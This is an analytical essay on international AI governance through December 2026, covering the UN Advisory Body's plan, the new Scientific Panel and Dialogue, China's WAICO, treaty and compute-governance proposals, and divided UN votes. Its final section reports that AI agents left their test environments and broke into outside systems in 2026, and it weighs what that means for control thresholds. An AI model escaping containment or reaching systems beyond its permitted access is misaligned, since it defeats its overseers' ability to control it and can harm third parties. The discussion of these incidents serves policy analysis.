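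The members explained that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organization. They had also limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. In addition, they had received feedback that states would have to accept treaty obligations before an institution could verify or enforce them.

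The advisory body's political judgement was probably right. Simon Chesterman, a law professor who was the group's principal researcher, writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that when governments discussed the matter at a UN summit in September 2024, there was no appetite or money for anything ambitious.

Countries had already struggled to agree on a much weaker measure, a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Nabil's essay *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, which predates the Advisory Body's first meeting, reports that five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight, including China and Israel, abstained.

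Members of the group also answered criticism that it was too timid by pointing out that they had only postponed the question of an agency. Amandeep Gill, a member and the Secretary-General's technology envoy, said an agency was unnecessary for now but might be needed one day, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. Another member, the lawyer Jimena Viveros, told Silicon Republic in an interview for *UN AI body* that plans for an agency with enforcement powers should stay under discussion.

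### Enforcement with and without a treaty

The UN AI Advisory Body thought that enforcement is sometimes possible without a treaty. Like Klein and Patrick six months earlier, its members praised FATF and the Financial Stability Board for managing financial risks without one.

In the next paragraph, however, the Advisory Body wrote that some kind of global mechanism might become essential to formalise red lines if AI regulation needs to be enforceable. It used "red line" to mean an outright prohibition, like the restrictions on human cloning. Elsewhere, it added that such a prohibition would work only with monitoring and worldwide support.

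Both positions can be right, because governments can tolerate more violations of some rules than of others. FATF puts pressure on a country gradually, and governments can accept some money laundering in the meantime. They could not wait like this with an AI system that nobody can control, because a single violation might do irreversible harm. The FATF model is therefore more convincing for ordinary safety standards than for red lines.

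### Start light, harden later

The members named three developments that could lead governments to reconsider an agency:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of emerging "superintelligence", which they said was not present in the systems of 2024

An agency might then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that states keep their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

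They also warned that it may be too late to respond if governments wait for a threat to emerge, because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque. They proposed that experts watch for emerging threats and that governments share information about incidents. The scientific panel could also commission research on whether the world needs an agency. The members wrote that continued assessment and dialogue would ensure that the world is not surprised.

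Governments that see a danger coming still have to negotiate a treaty, ratify it and build the means to check compliance. The Council of Europe convention took about five years to reach signature and is still not in force. The members' own example of gradual hardening, the limits on chemical weapons, ran from the Hague Convention of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Starting light is consistent with their warning only if the alarm comes years before the danger, or if governments do much of the work in advance.

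Not all the thresholds would give that much notice. Governments could act early on the threshold for uncontrollable AI because it refers to the prospect of such systems, but they would reach the threshold for untraceable systems only after someone had deployed them. The members did not specify what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. They left any decision to begin a formal process to member states, whose reluctance had helped rule out an agency in 2024.

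The plan would have been more coherent with more preparation. Governments could draft a treaty before they need it, or develop ways to inspect AI companies without exposing their secrets, but the members recommended neither. They did suggest risk thresholds as an early topic for the policy dialogue, which might at least have produced a measurable trigger for stronger powers.

Chesterman argues that major changes to global institutions require a crisis, as when the Second World War led to the United Nations. If he is right, a light network may have been the most that anyone could get in 2024. But the warning would also be harder to answer, because governments would create enforceable red lines only after the kind of disaster those lines should prevent. He considers the lack of red lines, particularly on uncontrollable AI, the main gap in global governance.

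He also cites the Montreal Protocol as proof that governments sometimes act quickly, but those governments already had a framework convention to build on.

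## 2025 to December 2026: new UN forums, a China-led organization and renewed calls for a treaty

Governments acted fairly quickly on the parts of the Advisory Body's plan that required the least of them. In September 2024, the month of the body's final report, all 193 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In August 2025 the General Assembly created two of the proposed bodies. According to the UN record of the session, they are a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks, opportunities and impact, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for discussing policy and building consensus.

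The Assembly adopted that resolution by consensus, and the Dialogue first met in July 2026, 22 months after the Advisory Body recommended it. The process probably moved this quickly in large part because neither body can impose binding obligations.

### The Scientific Panel and the first Dialogue

The consensus broke down in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the 40 experts. The United States requested a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2 over strong American objections, AP (2026) reported.

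The Panel released a preliminary report at the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. In September the Panel added a brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It has thus at least avoided the climate panel's six- or seven-year cycle.

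The Dialogue produced less. The co-chairs wrote a summary, and Guterres announced several initiatives, including a child safety pledge and an environmental transparency scheme. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, while Stokel-Walker gives over 3,000 people from 163 countries.

The governments' statements had little in common. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries at the UN, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. An analysis on EJIL: Talk! found one recurring theme, wider access to AI technology, that could lead to real commitments. It found very little in the statements about where governments might prevent AI from becoming a danger to peace. The Dialogue will meet again in New York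 in May 2027.

Governments have carried out two of the Advisory Body's seven proposals, the panel and the dialogue. In Geneva, Guterres announced versions of two more, a capacity-building network and a Global Fund for AI, though the announcement did not itself provide money for the fund. The other three, the standards exchange, the data framework and the AI office, were neither created in 2025 nor announced in Geneva.

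### Two maps of the regime complex

Meanwhile, researchers had begun to map existing institutions. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), summarises a 2025 working paper in which Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg coded more than a hundred of them. Geith and colleagues found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. The last finding counts against Klein and Patrick's hope that separate bodies would take on separate functions.

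Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, coded only fifteen institutions and instruments, but they also examined what each one is for. They scored three things:

- **Breadth** of membership runs from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to every state.
- **Formalization** runs from 0 to 5, with a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.
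- **Orientation** is the emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, minus the emphasis on rights and safety.

| Institution or instrument | Breadth | Orientation | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (as proposed) | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | 1.00 | +1.5 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
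| African Union AI strategy | 0.33 | +1.5 | 2 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 0.30 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | 0.40 | −1.5 | 4 |

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new body led by China, is open to any state, sets no test of political values and puts development first. Guey and colleagues conclude that no established global institution combines these three features. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies in their sample puts development at the centre of its work.

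The gap they describe exists, but their map makes it look somewhat larger than it is. UNESCO's recommendation is just as open and scores only half a point below China's 2023 initiative, so whether WAICO is alone in this position depends on the cutoff chosen. The orientation score also treats safety and development as opposites, so a body that strongly emphasizes both gets the same zero as one that emphasizes neither. Because Guey and colleagues wrote before the founding agreement was signed, they scored WAICO on China's stated intentions.

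### China's new organization

Premier Li Qiang announced the plan for WAICO in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency, lists China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founding members.

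Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty. This is almost certainly right, since it is a written agreement between states that creates an intergovernmental organization. But a treaty can establish an organization without regulating AI. The provisions Xinhua describes cover the organization's status, headquarters, principles and aims, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but include no limits on developers and no inspections. WAICO's work may well consist of training, aid and voluntary standards, in which case the treaty will have created another source of soft law.

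Klein and Patrick had feared that countries outside the G7 would form a rival club, but President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, which suggests that he did not see it mainly as a threat to the UN.

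Guey and colleagues think WAICO could compete with the Western clubs or complement the UN, but they consider it most likely that developing countries will use it to agree on a common position and then take that position to larger forums.

WAICO has so far done little to correct the exclusion that the Advisory Body measured. China, Indonesia and Russia belong to the G20, so they were not among the 118 countries left out of the main AI initiatives. Even if the other 26 founders were all among the 118, 92 would still be outside WAICO. Entry is open, but Guey and colleagues found that the proposal did not specify who would pay or who would make decisions. WAICO does, however, give its members a regular forum with China, one of the two leading countries in frontier AI, which the Council of Europe convention cannot offer.

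WAICO therefore looks like a second club for now, though it is open to new members. It would do more to address exclusion if many more developing countries joined and had real votes. If its members began writing technical standards that conflict with those of the G7 or the EU, Klein and Patrick's fear would seem much more justified.

### The argument for binding duties

None of these bodies restrains the companies that build frontier AI. People who want a treaty argue that voluntary bodies never will, because a developer that delays a model for safety work loses customers and investment to its rivals. They argue that a company can therefore keep a voluntary promise only while it loses little by doing so.

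The heads of the leading companies have come close to conceding this. By September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic was calling on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight caught up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details, Stokel-Walker reports. Their wish for rivals to agree suggests that the companies are unwilling to slow down alone.

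An agreement to slow down AI development would require a way to detect cheating. Inspectors would need access to data centres, chips and training records, which are among companies' and governments' most valuable secrets. A government is unlikely to grant foreign inspectors that access voluntarily, but it might do so under a legal duty that its rivals had also accepted.

In the white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a way to stop any AI training run that uses more than a fixed amount of computing power. One co-author is from the campaign group PauseAI. The paper compares the system to taxation, where a tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold the money from wages, and auditors check the accounts afterwards. For AI, governments would set a limit on computing power, license chips so that developers cannot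 easily exceed it, and audit supply chains and computing records. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others and, in particular, that auditors need a clear rule to identify violations.

That last argument does not quite establish the need for a treaty, because FATF assesses countries against clear standards that are not legally binding. The need for access is a better reason for a treaty, since FATF's assessors do not ask to see anything as sensitive as the training of a frontier model.

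In the white paper, Al Ramiah and colleagues also point out that any fixed limit on computing power in a treaty would soon become too lax, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less. They propose that experts revise the limit regularly, and note that the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without the European Parliament's full approval. A workable treaty would probably need a similar arrangement, with the duty to accept limits and inspections in the treaty itself and the numerical limits in rules that a technical body can change quickly.

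### Red lines, a declaration and a possible framework convention

Calls for binding rules have moved from campaigners to governments. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree on things AI must never do, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, governments are still far from such an agreement.

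A year later, Finland and Norway led a declaration at the UN that calls for binding international government oversight of frontier AI in place of self-regulation by companies. The European Union and more than 20 countries, including Singapore, signed it, according to Garekar (2026) in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, but most UN members did not. Garekar does not mention the United States or China as signatories, and an American signature would be very surprising given what President Trump told the General Assembly that week.

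The declaration is soft law, so it doesn't commit any government to negotiate a treaty. It shows that a group of governments wants more than voluntary codes, and they could start drafting a treaty without waiting for the rest. But a treaty among these countries alone would cover few of the leading AI developers.

On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should consider every option, and named a UN framework convention on AI safeguards as one of them. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He also thought the world might need a new institution to set common technical standards, and gave the International Telecommunication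 Union and the IAEA as examples.

A framework convention could begin with duties almost as light as those in a voluntary code, which would make it easier to sign but also to ignore. Its main value would be preparation, which the Advisory Body's plan lacked. Governments would already have a forum, a secretariat and a procedure for adding strict rules if the danger became obvious.

### The American refusal

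The United States opposes global governance of AI. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. At that meeting, Kratsios repeated the White House's objection, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

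American objections extend to soft law. The United States supported a non-binding UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one a year later. Its delegation said the text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This weakens one of the best practical arguments for voluntary rules, that they keep reluctant powers involved, because giving up on a treaty would not currently win American support at the UN.

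However, the Center on International Cooperation also reports a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. For now, these two countries, which matter most for frontier AI, seem more willing to work with each other directly than through a global body.

### The vote of November 2026

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian-written draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. Fewer than half of the UN's members voted in favour. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, and *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, both give 42. The full General Assembly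 was due to consider the draft in December.

The draft supports the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue, affirms the UN's central coordinating role, and calls for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a narrower digital divide. It excludes military AI and includes a paragraph on protecting human rights. It is not a treaty and would not start negotiations on one. The co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea.

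Many of the opponents objected to the process. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said Russia was trying to influence a separate UN negotiation on digital policy before it had properly begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said instead that some states opposed the draft because they did not want to give priority to helping developing countries or to voice concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology.

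The vote did not divide countries by their support for binding rules. Norway voted no two months after leading the declaration that called for binding oversight, and the EU, which had signed it, also opposed the draft. Developing countries did not vote as a bloc either. Mexico voted yes but asked governments to respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

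The vote does show that soft law can be divisive too. The same Assembly had created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus only fifteen months earlier.

### The case for a distributed network

Some experts see no need to bring these efforts together. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue for a "network of networks" in which many bodies work in parallel, so that if one is slow or fails, others can carry on. They think duplication is partly an advantage, because governments can try several approaches and see which work. They expect agreement to spread from the countries that matter most on each issue. For military AI, those are the United States and China, and the deal on AI incidents fits that pattern.

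Their main precedent is the internet, which has no central governing body. Loosely connected organizations of engineers, companies and others set its technical standards, with limited government involvement. This has worked for decades, although Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that the internet also spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security and privacy later.

The internet is a better precedent for technical standards than for safety limits. Network operators have a strong reason to follow its common protocols because ignoring them would cut them off from everyone else, but an AI developer may gain an advantage by ignoring a safety limit. Redundancy also helps less with restraint. If several bodies watch for dangerous incidents, one may notice what the others miss, but overlapping codes do not stop a company that has signed none of them.

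### Has AI crossed the Advisory Body's thresholds?

The Advisory Body had said that some developments, such as the prospect of AI that nobody can control, might justify an agency with stronger powers. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it emerged in 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into outside systems.

Supporters of a treaty can argue that this is the warning the Advisory Body had in mind. If developers cannot reliably contain today's agents during tests, they may do worse with more capable ones.

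A more cautious reading is that particular companies failed to secure particular tests. Investigators could trace agents to the company that built them, so the threshold for untraceable systems was not met. A system can also escape a test environment and still be stopped, and better security and national regulation might be enough to prevent another escape.

The first reading better fits the threshold, which covers the mere prospect of uncontrollable AI, although the cautious reading is right about what has happened so far. The incidents are at least a good reason to start preparing for inspections and drafting a treaty, even if they do not yet justify a full agency. The UN's timetable is slower. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create the Panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review the two bodies, and perhaps strengthen them,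 only in 2027 or 2028. Until then, any member state can put a resolution before the General Assembly.
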